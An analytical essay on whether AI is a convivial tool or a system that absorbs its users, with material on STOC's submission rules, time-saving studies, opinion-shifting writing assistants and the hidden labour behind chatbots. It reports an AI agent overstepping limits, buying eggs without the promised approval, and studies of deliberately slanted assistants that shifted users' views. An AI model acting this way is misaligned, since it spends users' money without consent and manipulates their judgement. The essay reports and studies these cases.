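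Employers have always decided which equipment their staff use, and a builder who requires power saws is not doing anything sinister. A mandate may also help people get through the early period when a new tool slows them down. The best argument against a mandate is that employees often know better than their managers where AI helps, and those who have to prove they use it may use it where it doesn't help.

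People can also come under pressure to use AI when no rule requires it. If most members of a team use AI to finish in two days what used to take three, the manager may start to plan for two. Someone who works without AI and still needs three days then falls behind.

### A conference that changed its rules for everyone

AI can also create obligations for people who do not use it. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its programme committee explained in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. Researchers who do this may be unable to answer basic questions about their own results, which defeats much of the point of holding a conference.

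The committee also worried about the number of submissions. The conference had received about 800 in each of the previous two years, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more if it did nothing. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, had tripled in a year to 60,000.

The 99 committee members debated the matter at length and voted for new rules, which they regard as experiments. Authors and reviewers may all use AI. Every author, with or without AI, must now do the following:

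- submit no more than five papers;
- put their name on each paper, so that reviewers know who wrote it;
- make the paper public;
- supply a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which one of the authors explains the work.

Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the committee treats a paper without a video as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Authors can use AI to prepare the slides but have to present the work themselves. STOC's *Call for Papers* also requires them to disclose any substantial use of AI. The committee suggests that all papers include a paragraph on AI methods, even if the authors used none.

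A mathematician can therefore keep working with pencil and paper, but she has to record a video because of how other people use AI. Illich's condition that a tool should impose no obligation to use it does not quite cover her case. She is like a pedestrian who owns no car but still has to walk half a mile to cross the motorway. The burden is modest, though, and she may benefit if the rules keep careless papers out.

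Despite the limit of five papers per author, STOC listed 1,665 submissions for 2027, just above the committee's range. If three committee members read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read, compared with about 24 for 800 papers, though in practice outside reviewers share the work. The committee asks reviewers to use AI only to support their own judgement, and nobody has to use it. But a reviewer with twice as many papers has a strong reason to accept the help, so an optional aid can become hard to do without.

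More papers do not necessarily leave the field worse off. Many of the extra papers may contain valuable results, and researchers could then learn more from the conference, provided they can find the good ones.

### Hours saved and work piling up

AI would be counterproductive in science if it left scientists with less knowledge. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere, comes closest to testing this. It surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who said on average that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. They put most of this time back into research. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk.

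In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall (2026) adds that 44 per cent of them thought their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but to find out what a protein does, somebody usually has to make it and test it in a living system.

A laboratory's backlog of untested hypotheses can grow even as the laboratory tests more of them. Suppose its scientists think of 10 hypotheses a month and test 8, so the backlog grows by 2. With AI they think of 20 and test 9, so it grows by 11. AI would be counterproductive only if the number of useful tests fell, perhaps because the scientists spent too long sorting through ideas or chose worse ones to test. The survey does not show that this has happened, but it does suggest that seven hours saved at a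 desk may produce much less than seven hours' worth of extra discoveries.

Scientists also spend some of the time they save checking the AI's output. Codreanu told Hall that among scientists who save time with AI, 89 per cent spend more than a tenth of that time checking, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. For a scientist who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and three quarters. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) examined the records of 1,819 scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on its output after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request called for more expertise. The records do not show how long the follow-up took, or what the scientists checked outside ChatGPT.

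The seven hours are also the scientists' own estimate. Google, which sells AI, carried out much of the study and recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users. Even without such bias, people can misjudge how much time AI saves them. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

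AI has improved a great deal since then. In February 2026, METR reported on a second trial, in which programmers from the first trial finished tasks in an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, though the margin of error included no effect. The trial probably understated the benefit, because many participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

Office workers have saved time too. In 2025 Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues reported a trial at 66 companies that gave randomly chosen employees an AI assistant for email, meetings and documents. Those who used it spent about two hours less on email each week, according to software logs. The researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of work. Neither trial measured scientists, so neither can confirm or refute the seven hours. Together they suggest that AI saves time, and that researchers should measure how much by timing the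 work.

Illich's method for cars gives a favourable result when applied to a chatbot user. Someone who takes home $20 an hour works one hour a month to pay for a $20 subscription. If AI saves them even two hours a week, they still gain about eight hours a month. Most of the possible losses fall on other people, such as a reviewer with 50 papers to read. A survey limited to users' own time will miss those losses.

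### Finding the watershed in time

One objection to Illich is that he offers no way to recognise a second watershed before a society has passed it. He conceded much of this, writing that an intolerable monopoly "cannot be defined in advance" and that people generally discover a radical monopoly only when it is too late. If so, his theory is least helpful while a system is young, which is when Hughes thought systems were easiest to change.

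Illich's partial answer was that research can identify roughly where a product begins to crowd out what people do for themselves, but only a political process can decide how much of this to accept. Leaving that decision to politics is reasonable, since no expert can calculate how much a town should value being able to walk to the shops. But the claim about research needs evidence, and he gave little. He put the threshold for transport at 15 miles per hour without citing measurements, and in the same essay he imagined a good transport system with a top speed of 25. Quinton and Stefani acknowledge that the limits for digital technology are still an open question.

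Critics also say that Illich undervalued industry. According to Quinton and Stefani, these critics object that people who insisted on autonomy would have to give up vaccines and computers, which only a large industrial base can produce. This is partly unfair, because Illich accepted some large-scale production. But he misjudged what it could achieve. In 1973 he predicted that efforts to feed the hungry would lead to worse starvation by 1985. By then the world had over 900 million more people, and food production had grown faster than the population. Ethiopia suffered a terrible famine in those years, but war and drought were major causes.

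Illich was also too suspicious of compulsion. He listed compulsory vaccination among the things people need protection from. But a vaccine can also protect the recipient's neighbours, and campaigns that were sometimes compulsory helped to eradicate smallpox by the end of the 1970s. Countries then stopped vaccinating the public against it, so a compulsory product had removed the need for itself, which is the reverse of a radical monopoly.

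People could track the loss of alternatives to AI without first agreeing on exactly when using it stops being optional. For example, a public office that introduces a chatbot could keep a telephone line answered by staff and publish how long callers wait. If the wait rose from five minutes to two hours, callers could still formally choose the telephone line, though most would have little option but to use the chatbot.

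## Whether an AI user can stand apart from the system

A telephone line with human staff protects people who do not want to use a chatbot, but not those who choose the chatbot and gradually come to think differently because of it. Illich had little to say about such people in 1973, because he assumed that anyone could look at a tool from outside, judge it and put it away. He later dropped this assumption, and some critics now apply his revised view to AI.

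### Why Illich changed his mind

Illich's proposals of the 1970s depended on a public that stood apart from its institutions. He wanted to end compulsory schooling, for example, because he thought schools defeated their own purpose. That plan needed citizens who could compare what schools promised with what they did. In the P2P Foundation's *Ivan Illich on the Transition Towards an Age of Systems*, David Cayley, a Canadian broadcaster who interviewed Illich at length, describes how Illich lost confidence in such a public during the 1980s. In 1998 Illich told Cayley that he had still been imagining someone who "stood in front of large institutions" and could at least hope to use them for his own ends.

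Illich now argued that a tool has to be distinct from its user, as a hammer is from the carpenter who leaves it on its hook and goes home. A system, in the sense Illich took from cybernetics (the study of feedback and control), includes the person who uses it. As Cayley puts it, "One uses a hammer but joins a network." Mitcham (2023), in *Postscript*, quotes a 1993 speech in honour of Ellul in which Illich spoke of a threshold at which education, transport and medicine absorb "the client into the tool".

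*Introduction to The age of systems in Illich's later thinking* (Robert, 2023) reports that Illich dated the idea of a tool to the twelfth century, when Theophilus described craftsmen's tools as if they were separable from the hands that held them. Aristotle had used one word for both the tool and the hand. Illich thought the idea came to an end around 1970 to 1980. He called the separation between tool and body "distality". The philosopher Martin Fortier rejected this notion and expected it to fail for lack of empirical evidence. Fortier had a point, because people were putting tools down long before anyone wrote about it.

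Illich counted the telephone as convivial, although callers in the 1970s also joined a network, so joining a network cannot be what absorbs people into a system. Feedback may explain this better. The telephone carried whatever the caller said and offered the same service the next day. A music service records what a listener plays and uses that record to choose what to offer next, which affects what the listener plays after that. The listener's behaviour becomes part of how the service works. Chatbots fit this description to some extent, since developers train them partly on users' ratings of their answers.

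### AI as an environment

Michael Sacasas bases his case on Illich's later work and on the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who held that a medium changes people's perception whatever its content. Sacasas argues that AI surrounds its users and alters how they perceive and judge while they concentrate on using it well. If so, careful use doesn't protect them, and confidence in their own care may make things worse. He regards smartphones and social media as a 20-year experiment that has already shown this.

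Most of Sacasas's direct evidence about AI is anecdotal, as he admits. A reader at a company with 600,000 employees told him that the teams using AI most carefully were losing the ability to tell a good option from a merely safe one. A computer scientist said over lunch that he could feel subtle shifts in his own judgement. But both had noticed AI's effects, so it had not absorbed them completely. Sacasas's remedy, which is to train the senses as Illich proposed, also assumes that people can regain some distance. His argument works better as a claim about degree. People may sometimes be able to notice what AI does to them, but not throughout constant use of a product that wears down their attention.

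### What the Pope wrote

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV issued *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) that deals with AI. He wrote that technology is neither a solution to humanity's problems in itself nor inherently evil, but that it is not neutral in practice because it acquires "the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it". According to a University of Vienna blog, this passage is close to the view of many scholars of technology that devices and social practices produce each other.

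The philosopher Antón Barba-Kay objected in his essay *Should the Lion Lie Down With the Electric Lamb?* (2026) that Leo had merely restated what people mean when they call technology neutral, which is that it can do good or harm and that people must decide well. Leo also calls AI a valuable tool that requires vigilance, and Barba-Kay replied that one might as well recommend cocaine on the same terms. In the passages Sacasas quotes, Barba-Kay argues that the word "tool" implies a limited set of uses, while AI has as many uses as language and, like a drug, changes the conditions under which people choose.

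Barba-Kay is right that Leo traces everything back to people. But Leo's list starts with those who devise and finance the technology, so even a careful user gets whatever they built into it. People who say "what matters is how you use it" usually overlook this. However, Leo's sentence leaves out unintended effects, such as the way cars moved shops and homes further apart.

In another passage, reproduced on bubbles.town, Barba-Kay grants that using a chatbot does not stop anyone from reading to a child or keeping an elderly person company. He says the loss is in "form", by which he seems to mean habits and incentives that people come to treat as compulsory. The blogger who quotes the passage admits to not fully understanding it. A possible example is a father who reads his daughter a bedtime story written by a chatbot. He loses no time with her, but he may start to regard making up stories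 as a chore for software.

Other Catholic commentators use the word "tool" more cautiously than Barba-Kay's criticism suggests. At the encyclical's launch, the theologian Anna Rowlands (2026) spoke well of technologies that "remain tools serving a clear good", which implies that some do not. The Jesuit Antonio Spadaro goes further. In Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas*, he describes AI as a mental, cultural and spiritual environment, and thinks the encyclical grew out of an awareness of this. An essay from the American Social Science Research Council draws the line differently from Sacasas, classing the internet as plainly a tool and AI as the exception because it could substitute for human agency.

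### The case for calling AI a tool

Anoush Margaryan, who studies digital work, gives the opposite advice in *AI is not an agent* (2025). She is replying to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had said on television that AI is an agent and not a tool. She defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention, and that monitors and reflects on its own conduct. She argues that machines cannot currently do this, so people who describe AI as a rival or a colleague give it a status it does not merit and draw attention away from whoever designs and controls it.

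Margaryan cites the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, who argue that developers should build AI systems as intelligent tools that help people flourish, not as proxies for human agency. They start from Aristotle, who imagined in the *Politics* shuttles that could weave by themselves, either obeying orders or anticipating them, and remarked that masters would then not need slaves. No hand guides an obedient shuttle, so it would be a tool only in the sense that a person gives it its purpose. A shuttle that anticipates orders is a harder case because it must also work out the purpose.

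"AI is a tool" is partly a factual claim and partly a recommendation. If machines could never be agents, nobody would need to urge developers to keep them as tools, so the recommendation makes more sense as advice about which designs to choose. Acemoglu (2026) makes the economic version of this argument in *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI*. He wants developers to build AI that expands what people can do, instead of trying to imitate people as the industry does now. He expects this to require regulation, antitrust enforcement and public investment, because technology reflects the interests of those who pay for it.

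Even if only people set an AI system's purposes, the user may set very few of them. A shopping chatbot can serve the retailer that pays for it, and an AI office assistant can serve the manager who wants a quota met. In both cases a person has chosen the goal, but the user may not know what it is. Margaryan accepts some of this, and warns that people who rely on AI may come to depend on the logic its makers encoded in it.

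### Markets, bureaucracies and large models

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models with writing, markets and bureaucracies. The comparison with markets draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who used the example of tin. If a mine closes, or someone finds a new use for the metal, the price rises and buyers everywhere use less of it without needing to know why. The price summarises an enormous amount of information and discards nearly all the detail.

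Farrell and colleagues think a large model similarly condenses what millions of people have written and lets others rework it. Someone who asks for help with a job application is therefore dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and the people who rated the model's answers.

This comparison offers a reply to Illich's later pessimism. People who use a market are part of it, since every purchase nudges the price, and hardly anyone can live outside it. Yet economists can study markets, and governments have changed them with deposit insurance and securities regulators. Print likewise acquired editors, peer review and libel laws. These institutions took a long time and much effort to build, and they worked unevenly. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, central banks watched a few summary figures and paid little attention to the trouble building in housing. Still, people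 inside a system have often found out what it was doing and changed it.

The weaker part of the argument is the claim that large models are no more agents than library catalogues are. Farrell and colleagues allowed that more agent-like systems might come later, but the claim has become less plausible since they wrote in March 2025. Developers now train models on problems with checkable solutions, which rewards a model for finding an answer that nobody has written down. They also connect models to software that carries out long tasks, which a library catalogue cannot do.

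Farrell and colleagues also suggest that models might make people think more alike, because a model is most accurate about whatever was common in its training data. They add that designers could instead use models to bring different perspectives together. Either way, it matters how many people use the same model. Newspapers are slanted too, but rival papers slant in different directions, whereas hundreds of millions of people may consult one model.

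### Do people notice?

In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested whether a slanted model can change the views of people who don't notice the slant. They ran two preregistered experiments in which a total of 2,582 participants wrote short pieces on disputed questions, such as the death penalty or the role of standardised tests in schools. Some participants had an AI assistant that offered to complete their sentences, which the researchers had set to favour one side. They could accept or ignore each suggestion.

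In a survey afterwards, people who had used the assistant expressed views closer to its position than people who had written alone. The difference was less than half a point on a five-point scale. Most of the assistant's users did not realise that its suggestions were slanted or had influenced them. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

Both sides of the dispute can find support here. The arguments in the suggestions did not fully account for the shift, so something about receiving them mid-sentence seems to matter, as McLuhan would have expected. But content matters too. In an earlier experiment with 1,506 people, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) gave some writers an assistant that argued that social media is good for society, and others an assistant that argued the opposite. The writers' opinions moved toward their assistant's position. This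 is hard to reconcile with McLuhan's remark that the content of a medium matters about as much as the stencilling on an atomic bomb.

Charley Johnson, a writer whom Sacasas quotes, concludes from recent studies that a person can reject every suggestion an AI makes and still come away with a changed opinion. This goes a little further than the studies' average effect can show, because participants chose whether to reject suggestions, and those who rejected them all differ from the rest in other ways. The researchers also slanted the suggestions deliberately, and ordinary assistants may be less slanted. They asked for opinions soon after the writing, so the effect may fade.

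The effect could also build up over repeated sessions, depending on how the assistant behaves. Suppose a user's opinion is 2 points away from an assistant's fixed position, and each session closes a tenth of the gap. After ten sessions the gap is 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.7 points, and her opinion will never go past the assistant's position. Now suppose the assistant always argues for a position half a point beyond her current one. Each session moves her a tenth of that, or 0.05 points, so after forty sessions she has moved 2 points and is still moving. This adaptive assistant is a system in Illich's sense, because her answers help determine where it moves her opinion. The experiments tested only assistants with a fixed slant.

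In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave studied judgement rather than opinion. In three experiments, 1,372 people tried to solve puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others.

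In the first experiment, people with a correct chatbot did 25 percentage points better than people without one, and people with a faulty chatbot did 15 points worse. Access to a chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they were doing did not remove the pattern, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender".

The surrender may be more sensible than it sounds. If the chatbot is right with probability *q*, and people respond to it as they did in the experiment, access changes their accuracy by 25*q* − 15(1 − *q*) points. Access therefore helps whenever *q* is above 37.5 per cent, and at 95 per cent the gain is 23 points. The experiment used trick questions with low stakes, and it is hard to catch the errors of a chatbot that sounds equally sure of everything. The extra confidence is more worrying, because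 someone who feels surer after a wrong answer has less reason to check the next one.

The two studies support Sacasas's point that vigilance protects people poorly, but not the idea that nobody can stand outside the system. The researchers stood outside it by comparing users with people who had no AI. A regulator or a university could run the same comparison on a commercial assistant and publish which way it leans. Users could then learn what they had failed to notice themselves.

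### Tool AI and agentic AI

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) belong to the post-growth school of economics, which holds that rich countries should stop pursuing growth for its own sake. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, they borrow Illich's terms to argue that AI can be convivial as a tool but not when it takes an agentic form that reduces people's autonomy. They therefore propose a compromise that puts "tool AI", specialised systems that people use to solve specific problems, ahead of "agentic AI", autonomous systems that decide on people's behalf. They also endorse a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting to change it.

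Their definitions combine two things that can come apart, how specialised a system is and whether it acts by itself.

| | A person acts on its output | It acts by itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Specialised** | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | A program that trades shares |
| **General** | A chatbot | A personal agent |

O'Neill and colleagues worry mainly about the right-hand column, where they see a risk of deception and of people permanently losing control. The proposal makes sense for those risks, but the same model can appear in either column. A chatbot becomes an agent when someone connects it to software that lets it take a series of actions, so a rule about agents would have to cover those connections as well as the model.

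The proposal does much less about the danger that concerns Sacasas. The writing assistant and the puzzle chatbot in the experiments could only offer words, and people took any actions themselves. Conversely, an agent that pays the gas bill on time has made a decision for its user but probably hasn't changed how she thinks.

### Letting an agent write and buy

Several companies now offer personal agents that browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user has connected. Some also start tasks unprompted. The user of such an agent doesn't guide the work and may not see most of it.

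Thinking in Public's *No, AI will not kill us all* (2026) makes the best case that people are still in charge. To act in the world, an AI agent needs computing power, energy, money and access rights, all of which people grant. People can also limit what agents do, just as the law can hold a car capable of 300 km/h to 30 outside a school. On this view, an agent with broad permissions and no oversight is a failure of governance.

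That is a good guide to where people can intervene, but permission covers far more than people have in mind when they give it. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find him cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery charges and a tip, although OpenAI had said Operator would ask before making purchases. Fowler had connected the account it used, but he had not decided to buy the eggs.

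Agents have become much more reliable since then, but a competent agent still makes choices that its user never considered. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers built a simulated market in which AI agents bought from other AI agents. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, so answering quickly gave sellers 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. A customer who asks such an agent for a good plumber has set the purpose, but the agent chooses largely by how quickly plumbers reply.

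Checking a small sample of the agent's work misses most of its bad decisions. Suppose it makes 200 small decisions a day and its user would object to 1 per cent of them. If she checks 20 a day, chosen at random, she will find a bad one about every five days and miss nine others for each one she finds. She would do better to require her approval for anything expensive or hard to undo, such as a payment above $50 or a message to her employer. A spending limit at the bank is better still, because the bank enforces it even if the agent misinterprets it.

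People delegated letters and shopping long before AI, and no one thought that employing a secretary made a merchant merely part of a system. But the secretary worked for the merchant. A company trains the personal AI agent, can change it overnight, and may earn a commission from the shops it buys from, so the user needs to know whose instructions the agent follows when her own don't cover a situation.

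A user can disconnect an AI agent from her bank card and inbox in about a minute. But if the agent has handled her correspondence for a year, she may first have to ask it what it has agreed to on her behalf.

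## How machines and AI systems hide labour

An AI agent can tell its user which emails it sent and what it bought, but not who marked the answers it learned from or what they earned, and the user would probably never think to ask. Some Marxist critics believe that all modern machines depend on this kind of ignorance. In their view, a machine seems productive in itself only because its owners don't see the workers and land elsewhere that keep it going. It is easy to confirm that AI hides labour, but the critics' argument implies that AI would be impossible if that labour cost more, which is harder to show.

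### From commodities to machines

A medieval serf who had to work on his lord's land knew who gained from his work. Someone who buys a shirt for £10 sees only a shirt and a price. Other people grew the cotton, spun it and sewed the seams, and their hours and wages helped to determine the price. Yet the price seems to be a property of the shirt, like its weight. Karl Marx called this commodity fetishism. In *Transhistorical perspectives on commodities, fetishism, and world-systems* (2023), the Swedish human ecologist Alf Hornborg quotes the central passage, in which Marx wrote that a relation between people takes on "the fantastic form of a relation between things". Europeans had used the word "fetish" for West African idols, which worshippers supposedly credited with powers of their own. Marx applied the word to Europeans, who he thought treated goods and money the same way.

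Hornborg thinks Marx should have gone further, because Marx criticised who owned the machines but accepted that the machines were productive. In *Symbolic technologies* (2001), Hornborg argues that people who call a machine productive overlook an unequal exchange, a mistake he calls machine fetishism. The machine saves time and space for its owner, but people elsewhere spend time and give up land to supply its fuel, materials and parts. Money hides the inequality, because £1,000 worth of one thing always looks like a fair exchange for £1,000 worth of another.

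Hornborg explains the idea with a folk tale in *Submitting to Objects*. A hungry tramp tells a housewife that he can make soup from a stone and asks only for a pot of water. As it boils, he says a little flour would improve it, then asks for the other ingredients one by one. In the end she is amazed that a stone can make such good soup. Hornborg compares the industrial machine to the stone because people credit it with what came from elsewhere.

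The comparison with stone soup goes too far, because the stone adds nothing to the soup, while a spinning machine does help turn cotton into yarn. Hornborg points out that a machine stops when its supplies stop, which shows that the supplies are necessary but not that the machine contributes nothing. In *Beyond Prometheanism* (2024), he makes the more moderate claim that technologies developed since the late eighteenth century depend as much on world prices of labour and land as on inventiveness.

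### What £1,000 of cotton cloth bought

Hornborg's main evidence is a calculation about the British cotton trade. In *Footprints in the cotton fields* (2006), he used historical statistics to estimate how much labour and land went into British textiles and into the goods Britain imported, then used exchange rates to find how much of one paid for the other. *Submitting to Objects* gives these results for a factory owner who sold £1,000 worth of cotton textiles in 1850.

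| | Britain gave | Britain received |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 4,092 hours | 32,619 hours, mostly by slaves on cotton plantations |
| Land | The site of a textile factory | A year's yield from 58.6 hectares |

Britain therefore exchanged each hour of its own labour for about eight hours of labour overseas. If a working year is 3,000 hours, a figure Hornborg uses elsewhere, Britain exchanged about 1.4 years of work for nearly 11 years of work overseas.

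The result depends on prices as well as methods of production. If raw cotton had cost twice as much, £1,000 would have bought half as much cotton, which took about 16,300 hours of labour and 29 hectares of land to produce, and the ratio would have fallen to four to one. This is why Hornborg regards the price of cotton as one reason the steam-powered mill was worthwhile.

The table leaves out the plantation labour already in the cloth that Britain sold. If raw cotton made up a third of the cloth's price, the £1,000 of cloth would contain about 10,900 hours of plantation labour, which Britain was passing on to its customers. The exchange would still be very unequal, with Britain making a net gain of about 21,700 hours for 4,092, or roughly five to one.

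However, an unequal exchange of hours can happen without anybody losing by it. Suppose an independent farmer would need 20 hours to spin and weave a piece of cloth by hand. Instead, she trades cotton that took her eight hours to grow for the same cloth, which a mill worker made in one hour. She has exchanged eight hours of work for one, but saved herself 12. The slaves who grew most of Britain's cotton had no such choice, and the planters kept the proceeds. Slavery made the real cotton trade exploitative, regardless of the ratio of hours.

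Hornborg treats hours of labour and hectares of land as physical quantities that researchers can count even where there are no prices. He does not claim that hours measure what goods are worth, and he rejects Marx's theory that labour alone creates value. The Inca empire, for example, had no money but gave each soldier two tunics a year. Ragnheidur Bogadóttir, whose research Hornborg uses, estimated that a tunic took 233 hours to make. For a full year's service, a soldier received 466 hours of other people's work in cloth, plus food, lodging and weapons. The count can reveal a large imbalance, but whether the exchange was unjust depends on other facts, such as whether the soldier could refuse.

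In a rival explanation, Britain mechanised more because labour was expensive at home than because it was cheap abroad. Broadberry and Gupta (2009), in *Lancashire, India, and shifting competitive advantage in cotton textiles, 1700–1850*, point out that British wages in the early eighteenth century were more than four times those in India, then the world's major exporter of cotton textiles. This gave British producers good reason to replace workers with machines. Imports still helped, because without them faster machines would have raised the price of raw cotton and lowered the price of cloth, leaving the mills with less profit and less reason to invent.

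The claim about land faces a stronger objection. Theodoridis, Warde and Kander (2018), in *Trade and overcoming land constraints in British industrialization*, looked at most of Britain's trade instead of a few goods. They counted the fields and forests needed to produce its imports, and the coal that Britain exported or burned to make exports such as iron. They converted the coal to land by estimating how much woodland could have supplied the same heat year after year, assuming that an acre yields 0.85 to 1.2 tons of dry wood annually. A ton of coal gives roughly as much heat as two tons of wood, so it replaces a year's growth on about 1.7 to 2.4 acres.

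By this measure Britain exported more land than it imported, except in the early nineteenth century. Even then the largest demand on North American land came from potash rather than cotton. Settlers made potash from the ashes of trees they had cleared. Theodoridis and colleagues also report an earlier study by Schandl and Schulz, who compared imports and exports by weight. Britain's imports and exports were nearly equal in 1852, at 5.1 and 4.9 million tonnes, but by 1913 it exported more than twice the weight it imported.

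Hornborg could rightly reply that the woodland is imaginary, whereas cotton took up real fields. But foreign buyers did receive heat and iron that they would otherwise have needed wood to produce. Theodoridis and colleagues did not count labour, and they warn against drawing conclusions about exploitation from land alone. Their findings therefore weaken Hornborg's case that British industry as a whole depended on foreign land, but do not affect his figures for labour.

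### Extension or fetish

Philosophers have more often described technology as an extension of the person, as when a telescope extends the eye. *Technology as a Strategy of the Human* (Pieper, 2024) contrasts this view with Hornborg's. A driver who can visit relatives 300 kilometres away in three hours has gained an ability, regardless of Illich's calculation of average speeds. Someone who sees the car as a fetish looks beyond the driver to the oil fields, mines and factories, and asks who lost time or land so that the driver could gain it.

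Pieper thinks that both views describe the same process, which he calls functional simplification, adapting a phrase from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. A working device turns a long chain of causes into one dependable step. Someone who presses a light switch can ignore the wiring, and can also ignore the power station's staff because wages and contracts ensure that they turn up. Technology therefore simplifies social causes as well as physical ones, and Pieper concludes that it partly consists of social arrangements. People make a fetish of technology when they treat those arrangements as though they were laws of physics. A strike shows the difference, because it can ground an aircraft that is physically able to fly.

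AI makes such a strike less effective. In 2023 more than 150 people in Nairobi who had done moderation and labelling work for the systems behind ChatGPT, Facebook and TikTok voted to form a union. Facebook needs moderators every day, but ChatGPT would have kept answering questions even if all its former labellers had refused to work again, because training had already built their judgements into its parameters. Their refusal could still have delayed the next model.

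Pieper also compares Hornborg with the geographer David Harvey, who accepts that machines have real powers but objects to how capitalists use them. Hornborg thinks modern machines would lose those powers without unequal exchange. One way to choose between these views is to ask whether a given system would still be affordable if the workers it depends on earned much more.

### How skill enchants

The British anthropologist Alfred Gell described another way people can lose sight of how a thing was made. In *The Technology of Enchantment and the Enchantment of Technology* (1992), he recalled visiting Salisbury Cathedral when he was about eleven. The building made little impression on him, but a matchstick model of it fascinated him. He knew what it was like to handle matchsticks and glue, so he could try to imagine making the model himself, but he failed. Gell thought this failure is what enchants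 people. His main example was the carved prow-boards on canoes from the Trobriand Islands, near New Guinea. The carving was meant to dazzle trading partners on other islands, who would take such skill as a sign of magical power and give up their valuables more readily.

In a 1988 essay discussed in Cearns's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Gell treated magic as an "ideal technology", a standard that every real technique falls short of. He described highlanders in New Guinea who made salt by burning water plants, filtering the ashes and boiling down the brine. They recited magic formulas at each stage, which gave the technique authority but did not replace it. Cearns thinks AI enchants people in a similar way, because users tend to believe a confident answer when they can't see how the model produced it.

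Gell's account fits chatbots well in one respect. Most people know how long it takes to write a good letter, so a letter that appears in five seconds astonishes them. But the Trobrianders' partners knew that somebody had carved the board, whereas a chatbot's users are more likely to credit the model, or perhaps its engineers, because the screen shows no sign of the people who wrote the text the model learned from or judged its earlier answers.

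### From a worker's judgement to a chatbot's answer

Cearns compares this hidden work to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century machine that appeared to play chess while a human player inside it chose the moves. Amazon later gave the name to a website where people do small paid tasks such as sorting and labelling. Some AI products have been quite similar to the original machine. In 2024 The Information reported that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in Amazon's checkout-free shops in 2022, though Amazon disputed this. A chatbot is different because it composes its answers without a hidden person, but people did their work earlier, in roughly the following way.

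1. A worker, often called an annotator, reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one.
2. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score. If two answers score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person would prefer the first is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). A lead of 2 points means a chance of about 88 per cent.
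3. The chatbot writes a great many new answers, the reward model scores them, and software adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. No annotator needs to read these answers.
4. Other workers rate samples of the finished chatbot's answers for accuracy and tone, and the developer uses their ratings in the next round.

Moderation work becomes part of the product in a similar way. Workers read passages and label the violent or abusive ones, and the developer uses those labels to train a filter to recognise similar passages.

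A small amount of this labour can make a large difference. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, describes training models with the help of about 40 contractors. People preferred the answers of the resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. So few people could have so much influence because, in the third step, the reward model applies their judgements repeatedly.

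The largest body of hidden work in AI is the writing that models learn from, done by people no AI company hired. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated copies of their books. The judge had already ruled that training on books the company had bought was lawful, so most writers can't expect a similar payment.

### Pay and conditions

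The best-known case of badly paid AI work is from Kenya. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to label passages about subjects such as child abuse and torture for a safety filter. Workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts with Sama set an hourly rate of $12.50. Sama replied that workers earned up to $3.74 an hour, and that the $12.50 also covered buildings, benefits and managers.

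Hornborg's method can be applied to the contracts, which were worth about $200,000, enough for 16,000 hours at $12.50. The same money would have bought 2,000 hours from an engineer who cost $100 an hour. The ratio of eight to one is the same as in the cotton trade, but this is a coincidence, and a different salary would change it. The comparison with cotton is also limited because Sama's staff were employees and could leave, even if they had few good alternatives.

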